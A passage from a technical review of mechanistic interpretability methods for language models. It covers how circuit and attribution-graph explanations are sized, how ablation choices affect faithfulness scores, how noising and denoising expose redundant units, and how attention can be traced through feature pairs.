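The scores are averages over 100 prompts. Cross-Layer TopK did best because it gave most of the middle layers, which are the hardest to imitate, 12 to 14 features each and the last layer fewer than one on average. The improvement is modest, and 38 per cent of the influence still comes from error nodes. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction error but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute that high score to its larger number of active features, which is a reason to compare dictionaries at equal sparsity.

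Completeness scores from different studies are hard to compare. The best design here has a replacement score of 0.62, almost the same as the 0.61 of the cross-layer graph for "telephone", but its completeness score is 0.90 instead of 0.80. By the formula above, its paths average about four steps instead of two, so its higher completeness score doesn't mean that its graphs explain more of the output.

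### From the top token to the whole prediction

Kervadec and colleagues measured the trade-off on the original networks, without learned features. They extracted traces of 26 sizes from each of their ten models, using 5,000 sequences from Wikipedia articles. They then set every edge outside the trace to zero and compared the resulting probabilities P̂ with the full model's probabilities P by the total variation distance:

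distance = ½ Σᵥ |P(v) − P̂(v)|

The distance between the trace's prediction and the model's is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the model gives "are" 60 per cent, "were" 30 and "have" 10, and the trace gives them 90, 10 and 0. The trace has the right top token, but its distance from the model is 0.3. An explanation can therefore be much shorter if it only has to account for the top token rather than the whole distribution.

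Traces with less than 0.01 per cent of the edges did badly. The error fell steeply between 0.01 and 1 per cent: 0.1 per cent of the edges was enough for the most likely token, and 1 per cent recovered 40 to 60 per cent of the probability mass. Beyond 1 per cent, each extra edge added little, and recovering more than 60 per cent of the mass took roughly ten times as many edges, or about 500,000 for the earlier 100-token prompt.

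Traces that keep only 0.1 per cent of the full graph's edges have a different makeup from larger ones. About half of their edges belong to attention, compared with more than 99 per cent in the full graph. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, roughly 80 per cent of the edges in traces this small come from the early and early-middle layers. Later layers and attention contribute more as the trace grows.

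Unrelated inputs also share much of this core. For two random sentences, about half of the components that appeared in either core appeared in both. Recovering the top token may therefore depend partly on components that the model uses for almost any text, and those would not explain why it chose this token. Kervadec and colleagues suggest 0.1 per cent as the smallest scale for a basically faithful circuit, though they accept that better methods might find smaller ones.

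Some outputs also need longer explanations than others. Traces tended to be larger when the model was less certain, with an average correlation of 0.22, and smaller when the most likely token was a common word, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.45. These correlations are fairly weak, but they mean a fixed number of edges will explain some predictions better than others.

The percentages are upper limits on the size needed, because ranking edges by vector size does not find the smallest trace. They also depend on zero ablation, though Kervadec and colleagues got consistent results with a gentler way of removing attention edges.

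### Six units or 150

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, showed how much the size of an explanation depends on the test it has to pass. Their units are pieces of the weights. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices, plus a small remainder:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each term is a weight subcomponent, which takes the dot product of its input with the vector V_c and writes the result along the vector U_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues split 24 matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 were in use, and an average token position needed 205.

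On "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To explain this, the researchers assigned each subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 and trained as many as possible towards zero while keeping "her" likely. They tested the result by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask, where 1 leaves it intact and 0 removes it. The mask could take any value from the subcomponent's importance up to 1, so an unimportant one could be absent, fully present or anything in between. They chose the masks in three ways:

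- set every mask equal to the importance, which removes all the unimportant subcomponents together;
- choose each mask at random within its range;
- choose the masks by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible, which they call adversarial masking.

Pruning with only the first kind of mask left six subcomponents in two pathways. One pathway carries information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost" through the last layer's attention. The other responds to the verb and promotes pronouns that could follow it. The six subcomponents raised the probability of "her" to 0.895, well above the model's own. They gave "her" the same probability after "The lady lost".

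Adversarial masking reduced the probability of "her" from 0.895 to below 0.0005. Six subcomponents are enough to promote "her", but Bushnaq and colleagues explain that these subcomponents cannot suppress pathways that would predict something else. Removing everything else at once hides this problem, because it removes the competing pathways along with whatever normally suppresses them. An adversary can keep the competing pathways and remove what suppresses them, exploiting the same weakness as in the example of the units that add 2 and subtract 2.

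Pruning with random and adversarial masks instead produced a larger explanation, with 150 subcomponents. The table shows the probability of the correct pronoun for this prompt and for "The prince lost", where the model assigns "his" a probability of 0.512.

| Explanation | Subcomponents | All others removed | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", simple pruning | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
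| "her", adversarial pruning | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "his", adversarial pruning | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

Random masks were not a hard enough test. An explanation pruned with random masks alone had 14 subcomponents, and its adversarial score was also below 0.0005.

The six subcomponents are still useful because they are almost exactly the strongest contributors in the two main pathways of the larger graph, but the other subcomponents matter too. The larger graphs are also somewhat consistent, with 95 of the 150 subcomponents for "her" appearing at the same positions in the graph for "his".

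But 150 is not the true size either, because the adversary can still lower this graph's probability to 0.443 with only four steps of gradient ascent. The decomposition of the whole model also fails under stronger attacks. Its KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 with 20 steps and 25 with 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, because some combinations of masks may never correspond to anything that happens on real text. Making the explanation robust to those combinations would lengthen it without making it more accurate.

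Neither graph explains why the model gave "her" a probability of only 58.6 per cent. The pruning rewarded a high probability for "her", so there was no reason to keep subcomponents that only lower it. Pruning to match the model's whole output distribution would suit that question better, but would probably require more units.

### Training a model to have smaller circuits

Another way to shorten explanations is to change the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. The sparsest models kept about 1 in 1,000 weights. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

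"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" (Gao et al., 2025) tested models whose weights are mostly zero on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, the paper searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss when everything outside it was fixed at its mean activation. Repeating the search for a range of losses gave a curve of circuit size against loss. At any given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Fixing a circuit at its mean activation while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

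The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and each edge is a single weight. One neuron in the first MLP detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close its brackets wrongly. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

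*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be understood individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

The main drawback of sparse models is their inefficiency. Gao and colleagues had to train them from scratch and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also found it hard to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. To explain existing dense models, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of the dense model. The results are preliminary, and any resulting explanation would again depend on how well a replacement imitates the original.

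*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) starts from an existing model instead. The method ranks the model's connections by importance and cuts the lowest-ranked 30 per cent. It then trains a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to the frozen model, to restore the original model's outputs through the remaining connections. If accuracy on the task or performance on other text falls too far, the method undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

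Across four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, the final circuits were smaller than those from the best standard method in 30 of 32 cases. They were 8.1 times smaller on average and up to 316 times smaller. The same search without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so most of the gain came from changing the weights. On the "Mary and John" task, cutting the circuit's edges lowered accuracy from 99 to 52 per cent, close to chance, while cutting the same number of random edges left it at 98 per cent.

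Testing every subset of a circuit's edges is possible only when the circuit is small. Senthil Kumar did this for the 19 circuits with at most 13 edges and found that 11 were exactly minimal. The other eight contained removable edges, and in the worst case three of the 12 edges were enough.

However, the condensed circuit describes the adapted model, whose perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by a median of 9 per cent on Wikipedia articles. The circuit gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5 per cent of test examples, with a median KL divergence of 0.215. On the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, it kept all three main name mover heads but dropped three of the eight backup heads, so it leaves out part of how the original model responds to damage. The edge count also excludes the adapter and any computation inside the remaining heads and MLPs,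 so some of the complexity may have moved into the nodes.

The gains were smaller for other behaviours, averaging 5.1 times for subject-verb agreement and 2.7 times for completing Python documentation. The largest circuit still had 1,976 edges. Both training methods are better suited to studying a narrow behaviour than to explaining an unexpected output from a model already in use, because the explanation may not apply to the model that produced the output.

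### Where to stop

Researchers who report a single circuit size can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a standard model with an adversarially trained one on the "Mary and John" task. At 85 per cent faithfulness, the two circuits are the same size. At higher targets, the adversarially trained model has the smaller circuit, because the standard model's faithfulness levels off as edges are added and closing the remaining gap takes many more of them. But the standard model scores better on a common summary measure, the area under the curve (0.87 against 0.60), mostly because of small subgraphs that don't reproduce the behaviour well.

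It is therefore better to report the whole curve of completeness against size, or at least three or four points on it, and to mark the size chosen for the explanation. The report should give the formula for the measure, since a completeness of 0.1 is good for a circuit but very poor for an attribution graph. It should also state the kind of unit counted and what replaced the units left out. For an attribution graph, giving both the replacement score and the completeness score keeps long paths from making the result look better than it is.

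How short an explanation can be depends on its purpose. If the goal is to find a few units that can change an answer, a short list such as the six subcomponents may be enough, and the researcher can stop when further units add no new step to the account. A claim that nothing else in the model matters needs a much harder test, in which the researcher removes different combinations of the omitted units and looks for the most damaging combination. If the explanation fails this test, the researcher can add units or make a weaker claim, such as that these are the strongest contributors. In either case, a random set of the same number of units gives a baseline for how much of the score comes from size alone.

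## Testing whether the traced units are causes

An attribution graph describes a local replacement model, an error-corrected stand-in for the original network. This model matches the network only on the traced prompt because its error terms are specific to that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but deviates from it elsewhere.

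To test whether a unit caused the output, we have to ask what would have happened without it. This moves the model away from the point where the replacement model and the original agree, so a trace is a hypothesis about the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likens the replacement model to a model organism in biology, from which we can learn about another species only to the extent that the two are alike.

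### From a trace to a prediction

A test of a trace has four steps:

1. Write down what the trace predicts if a unit changes: which later units should fall, which should stay the same, and what should happen to the output.
2. Change the unit in the original model. As *DifFRACT* points out, a graph can be consistent with its replacement model and still mispredict the original.
3. Measure the later units as well as the output.
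4. Make the same change to control units, such as equally active units that the trace leaves out.

The original model contains no transcoder features, so the researcher intervenes on a feature by changing the MLP's output. To multiply the feature's activation z by M, the researcher adds (M − 1) z d to that output, where d is the feature's decoder vector. Setting M to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to −1 reverses it.

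Ameisen and colleagues tested a graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their 18-layer model completes with "basketball". The graph has two parallel routes, one from "plays" and "sport" and one from the name. Suppressing the group of features on either route greatly reduced the logit of "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group. The drop in the logit alone could not have confirmed that the routes are parallel, because suppressing either group would also have lowered the logit if both were part of a single chain.

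The graph for 36 + 59 was tested in the same way. Suppressing the features for either number's last digit suppressed the whole last-digit route and left the route that estimates the size of the sum mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the numbers' approximate size did the opposite. The routes are therefore at least partly separate, although the graph did not exactly predict every wrong answer that resulted.

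Without controls, a drop in the output may show only that the model works less well when disturbed. The control units need to be in the same layers and at the same token positions as the traced units, and to be changed by the same amount.

### Constrained and iterative patching

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, which complicates the intervention. If a researcher adds the feature's vector at both layer 2 and layer 3 in one run, they may count part of the effect twice, because the layer-2 addition may already cause part of what layer 3 writes in the original model.

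Constrained patching avoids this by holding the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers at values calculated in advance to include the change. Only later layers can respond freely. Iterative patching recomputes the features inside the range as the change spreads, so it includes knock-on effects there, but errors build up as it repeatedly encodes and decodes the features. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing a graph because it makes a more precise change.

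The results depend on where the range ends. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act mainly through groups such as "say _A" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and later. If the range includes those layers, their MLPs cannot respond, and the experiment blocks the route it is meant to test. If the graph is right, the effect on the output should level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range extends further.

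Constrained patching also nearly guarantees that direct edges will pass the test. The weight of an edge from feature A to feature B is the amount that A's vector adds to B's input. Removing A subtracts the same vector from the residual stream, so the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge. This also holds for routes through attention, because the researchers freeze the attention weights in the experiment too. If the patching range ends at B's layer, the edge is certain to pass.

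Suppose the graph shows that A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a token. The changes in C and the token test this chain because they depend on how the real MLPs respond to a weaker B, but a fall in B itself is no evidence for the chain.

### How well the predictions hold

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. In this test, influence predicted changes in the output better than direct edges did. They also compared each feature's influence on later features with the change in those features' activations, and found a Spearman correlation (a correlation between rankings) of 0.72. Relatively few pairs had a large influence but no ablation effect. Some of the pairs have direct edges, though, so the correlation probably overstates how well influence predicts more distant effects.

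In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared how the two models' activations moved. One layer later, the movements had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over later layers, the replacement model became gradually less accurate about the direction of the change and could be wildly wrong about its size. They suspect that this is because the replacement model does not recalculate normalisation, which would rescale the stream after a change. Larger dictionaries gave slightly worse results. It is therefore much safer to predict that a unit's activation will fall a few layers later than to predict how far a distant unit's activation will fall.

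To change the output noticeably, the researchers often had to go beyond removing features and set them to negative multiples of their original values. Reversing the single feature in the "say _A" group hardly affected the acronym, but multiplying it by −5 changed it. They think stronger interventions are needed to make up for the parts of each mechanism that their experiments don't capture.

That is plausible, but it weakens the evidence. A transcoder feature's activation is never negative, so multiplying it by −5 creates a state that the feature cannot produce by itself. Ameisen and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. A fair control would use the same search over strengths and layers, as Birardi and Paulo did for random features.

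### How the choice of ablation changes the verdict

Tests of whole circuits leave even more to the researcher. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices:

- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths;
- what value to put in place of an activation;
- which token positions to change;
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one;
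- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

One paper compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices about how to ablate. It then retested the 26-head circuit for "Mary and John" sentences, whose original score was 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score, and the median was well above 100 per cent in the version that best matched the original hypothesis. Replacing activations with values from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name the higher logit.

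Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the result. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100 per cent. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75 per cent and 200 per cent, which average to 137.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues found large differences between prompts in the real circuit too, so the circuit can fail on many prompts even when the average is near 100 per cent.

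Miller and colleagues use one example to explain why ACDC had recovered the circuits of two compiled transformers with zero ablation but not with counterfactual ablation. One of the compiled programs calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". An edge from the input to an attention head carries each token's position, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under counterfactual ablation, which leaves it unchanged. The earlier study had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues defined it by counterfactual ablation instead, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered it perfectly.

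The choice of ablation therefore affects which questions the test can answer. For example, replacing activations with their average over prompts that all require a name will hide how the model decides to output a name at all.

Later benchmarks address this by fixing the choice. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, assigns each example a particular counterfactual prompt because the counterfactual largely defines the task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used MIB and scored circuits over a range of sizes. Methods that combined several rankings or filtered out components with unstable effects did particularly well. Fixed rules make methods comparable, but they do not show that a circuit would pass under different rules. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) instead treats the interventions as part of the claim, so passing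 a test with mild swaps of activations is a different result from passing one with severe swaps.

### Redundant and interacting causes

Ablating one unit at a time can miss redundant units that are active together, as well as backups that become active only when another unit fails. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two active neurons that each push a later neuron close to its maximum activation, so removing either one barely changes the later neuron's activation.

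The remedy is to test for both necessity and sufficiency. The necessity test, called noising, puts counterfactual values into the original run, and the sufficiency test, called denoising, restores original values in the counterfactual run. Suppose units A and B are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, and C combines them. The table shows A's effect on C under each test, and the interaction, which is the noising effect minus the denoising effect.

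| How C combines A and B | Noising effect of A | Denoising effect of A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: C needs both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR: either is enough | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Addition: C = A + B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR: C needs exactly one | −1 | 1 | −2 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* uses these differences to sort edges. The method searches for one circuit by noising and another of about the same size by denoising. It labels an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do. To check the labels in GPT-2 small, the researchers removed one or two edges into the same unit. For AND edges, removing the second added little damage. For OR edges, removing the first did little damage, and removing the second did most of it. For additive edges, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

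The OR edges on the "Mary and John" task came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as we would expect of backups. At equal size, circuits from the combined search were about as faithful as those from noising alone, and removing them damaged the model more. However, the sorting does not cover XOR. In the table, A changes C in both directions, so the method would label an XOR edge additive, even though removing both A and B leaves C at 0.

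*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) measures interactions between each attention head and the rest of the model. In GPT-2 small, one name mover head has a denoising effect of 2.58 and an interaction of −2.28, so its noising effect is only 0.29. It ranks first by denoising but twelfth by noising. Denoising, in turn, shows almost no effect for the heads that detect the repeated name, because the counterfactual prompt has three different names and so no repetition for later heads to use.

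How closely the noising and denoising rankings agree depends on the prompts. Their rank correlation is 0.996 when the counterfactual changes only a word from singular to plural. On "Mary and John" sentences with three new names, it is 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The disagreement often doesn't appear in compiled transformers, since 99 of the 129 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked had essentially no interactions. A method that works on them may therefore still fail on a trained model.

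Interactions between groups can be large too. Ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, because the other heads favor the correct name when the circuit is intact and the wrong name when it is ablated. A negative interaction does not by itself identify a backup head. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had negative interactions but became no more important when the researchers ablated the name movers.

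### Chains of causes

The start of a chain can also have no overall effect on its end, even when each step is a real effect. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder. In a network, unit A may raise unit B, and B may raise the output, while A also triggers something that cancels B's effect. Confirming both edges does not show that A contributed to the output, so the whole chain needs its own test.

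A unit with little effect on the output may still belong in the explanation. An earlier circuit for numbered lists in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but showed no inputs to that feature. Mueller traced back from that feature instead of from the output. The new graph contained features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The original search left these out because it kept only units with a large enough effect on the output.

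Mueller advises ablating active units and also injecting activity into inactive ones. In 2024, Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet shown several active units in a large language model that were each fully sufficient. Known backups mostly become active after something else fails, and the effects of causes that act together often add up, so each cause can be detected.

### Searching over sets of units

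In *Slaying the Hydra*, published in October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues combine two ways of exposing interactions without testing every combination of units.

The first is to stop backups from responding. While patching a unit, the researcher pins some later units, called witnesses, to the values they had before the change. On the "Mary and John" task, the ordinary noising effect was 0.74 for the backup name mover heads and 0.14 for the primary ones. With witnesses pinned, the primary heads had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

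The second is to patch units in sets, so that a primary head and its backup sometimes change together. The method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets to try:

```
give every attention head a score of 0
for each set size k, from large to small:
    repeat:
        draw several sets of k heads, favouring high scores
        patch each set, and pin a chosen share of the later heads
        measure how much of the behaviour disappears
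        adjust the scores to favour sets that remove more of it
rank the heads by the adjustments recorded during training
```

Changing a large set of heads reveals effects that occur only when several heads change at once. Changing smaller sets then shows which of those heads matter.

The researchers tested the method on five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured faithfulness, necessity (the damage from patching the circuit) and specificity (that damage minus the average damage to other tasks). Each score is an average over circuit sizes, weighted toward small circuits, and higher is better. The comparison methods rank heads by signed scores.

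| Method | Faithfulness | Necessity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Attribution patching | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because the first uses whichever settings scored best in each case. There, JuntaLearner clearly beats the gradient methods but is only about as good as patching one head at a time. Its clearest advantage over exact patching is speed on the largest model, where training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task and exact patching took 97. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than exact patching.

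Starting with large sets of heads and shrinking them scored better than training on single heads, on every measure and every model. Witnesses helped much less. Pinning all the later heads lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama, and on Qwen3 it raised specificity but lowered the other two. The evidence supports testing units in groups more than it supports pinning. The main experiments covered only attention heads, so they do not show how well the method would find interactions among neurons or learned features.

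A large ablation effect does not show that a circuit is specific to its task. On Qwen3, integrated gradients matched the best methods on necessity for four of the five tasks, but its specificity was negative for three. The circuits for different tasks shared many of their top heads, and removing them damaged the other tasks more than the target task.

### A checklist for someone else's trace

- **Prediction:** did the researchers say in advance which later units should change and which should not?
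- **Model:** did they intervene in the original model or only in the replacement?
- **Distance:** which confirmed effects lie beyond the direct edges?
- **Strength:** did removing the unit change the output, or did it take a factor such as −5?
- **Controls:** did the control units get the same strengths, layers and number of attempts?
- **Ablation:** what replaced the activation, and does the result survive a different counterfactual prompt or replacement value?
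- **Redundancy:** did the researchers test by both noising and denoising, and did they ablate similar units together?
- **Specificity:** does ablating the units damage unrelated tasks as much as the one under study?
- **Spread:** for a claim about many prompts, on how many of them does the result hold?

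## Computation that a trace cannot show

Ablation can test the units in a trace, but it is poor at finding computation that the tracing method left out. Most of these omissions come from simplifications that keep an attribution graph linear or short enough to read, so they recur across prompts and a researcher can learn to recognise them.

### Frozen attention

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues traced this answer and found edges from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to "say Sally" features and to the output. The graph shows where the name came from, but not why the model attended to "Sally" instead of "visiting" or "sad".

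The graph can't explain why an attention head attends to particular tokens, because the method freezes the attention weights. An edge through a head shows what information the head moved between two tokens, but a unit that matters only because it directs attention may be missing from the graph.

The omission matters more in a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model what year the Second World War ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for "B" led back to the letter in the prompt and to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It left out how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer. The researchers looked outside the graph and found three features that seem to fire on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial.

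A graph may be missing computation if it runs almost directly from a word in the prompt to the same word in the output, or if an obviously relevant word has hardly any influence. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", for example, "National" has very little influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where heads attend. A researcher can check this by ablating a unit twice, once with the attention weights frozen and once with them free to change. The difference between the two results is the part of the unit's effect that comes from changes in attention.

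### Attribution to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to explain the attention weights themselves. Before the softmax, a head's attention score for two tokens is

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where x_q is the residual stream at the token that is attending (the query), x_k is the stream at the token it may attend to (the key), and W_QK is a fixed matrix. Each stream is a sum of features plus a bias and an error term. Multiplying out the two sums gives a separate term for every pair of features:

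contribution of i and j = aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ)

Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query, and aⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the key. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the factor in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The terms, including those for the biases and errors, add up to the full score. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already interpreted the attention behind a transcoder circuit, but Kamath and colleagues built the analysis into the graph.

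There are far too many pairs to read. With 100 active features at each token, one head has 10,000 pairs for every two tokens. In a 100-token prompt and a layer with 32 heads, that makes about 1.6 billion pairs. Kamath and colleagues therefore first work out which heads matter for a given edge. For a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer, the contribution of head h is

loading = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention weight of h

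where the matrices V_h and O_h determine what the head copies. The researcher then examines the feature pairs only for the heads with large loadings.

This calculation is impractical for ordinary transcoder graphs, where an edge can span many layers. At each layer, the information can pass through any one head or skip them all. With 32 heads per layer, five layers allow 33⁵ routes, or about 39 million, before counting the different tokens each route could pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers, so no edge can pass through a chain of heads.

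Autoencoders, however, do not replace the MLPs, so edges that pass through an MLP are again linear approximations around the current input and may not hold on other prompts. Kamath and colleagues also tried two methods that add learned features for the attention layers, but reconstruction errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graph.

### What the feature pairs explain

For "Aunt Sally", the method recovered two steps:

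1. At the token "Sally", some heads match a "first name" feature with a feature for titles that come before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." They bring over the information that the previous word was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", other heads look for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. They attend to "Sally" and copy it.

To test the second step, the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the key side of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads. They suspect that later heads compensate when their attention isn't frozen. The analysis leaves out the effect of word order, so it doesn't explain which name the model would choose if the text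 mentioned several aunts.

Several contributions can also lead a head to attend to the same token. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", one contribution matches "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary". A separate contribution matches the aunt-and-uncle features at the two tokens. A description that gave only one match would be incomplete.

In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads tend to attend to correct answers on any prompt, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to option A or C, and report that the results support the mechanism.

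Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" Their most surprising result was that some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, leading to "Yes", while others do so when they clash, leading to "No". They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with "yellow". Features at "banana" provide strong input in both cases, and the small differences between those features don't explain the opposite answers. The answer depends mainly on which heads carry the information, and the original graphs did not record that.

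Reducing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", apparently by checking whether the numbers fit a sequence with steps of 5. The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first computes the right answer and then compares it with the one in the question.

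### What remains unexplained about attention

The feature pairs explain a token's attention score, but the softmax makes its share of attention depend on the scores at other positions too. If two tokens score 5 and 3, the first gets 88 per cent of the attention between them. If the second token's score rises to 7, the first token's share drops to 12 per cent, although its own score and the feature pairs behind it are unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but they still have to find the important competing positions by hand.

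A model may also spread one attention behaviour over several heads, which makes it misleading to interpret each head separately. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) describes early work on this problem, prompted partly by a toy model that stores attention features this way. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the attention layer with Lorsa, a sparse substitute that separates the layer's behaviour into components that people can understand individually.

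The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined Lorsa with transcoders, so attention components and MLP features appear as nodes in the same graph. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool that produces these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention node, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the features and feature pairs that contribute most to where it attends. The combined method requires training a second kind of dictionary. Kamath and colleagues rejected similar replacements because errors accumulated, so users should check how much of each graph's influence comes from error nodes.

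*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable components. It finds components for categories of meaning and for binding, which is how a model keeps track of which items belong together.

Changing the model can also make attention easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. Accounting for 90 per cent of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the resulting model than in the original. As with other methods that retrain a model, the simpler explanation may not apply to the original.

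### Traces that end in error nodes

Even when they included attention, Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain the multiple-choice answer. The "correct answer" features on 1945 seemed to depend on features representing 1945 as the year the war ended and on "end of World War 2" features in the question. But error nodes hid the inputs that came from other tokens, so they could not see how the model combined this information.

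An error node may contain a concept that the dictionary has no feature for, and the concept is then unlabelled in the graph. The oddly capitalised request that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, described earlier, is an extreme case, because error nodes made it impossible to trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

A joint review by researchers from five organisations, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, reports that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. This problem shows up when the largest inputs to a key feature are error nodes. An average score for the whole graph can hide it, because the missing information may be concentrated at an important step.

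Ameisen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries helped, but with diminishing returns. The review recommends training transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. A replacement model that matches the original model's predictions more closely is not necessarily easier to trace. When a GPT-2 dictionary in the review was trained to match the whole model's predictions as well as individual MLP outputs, the KL divergence from the original predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

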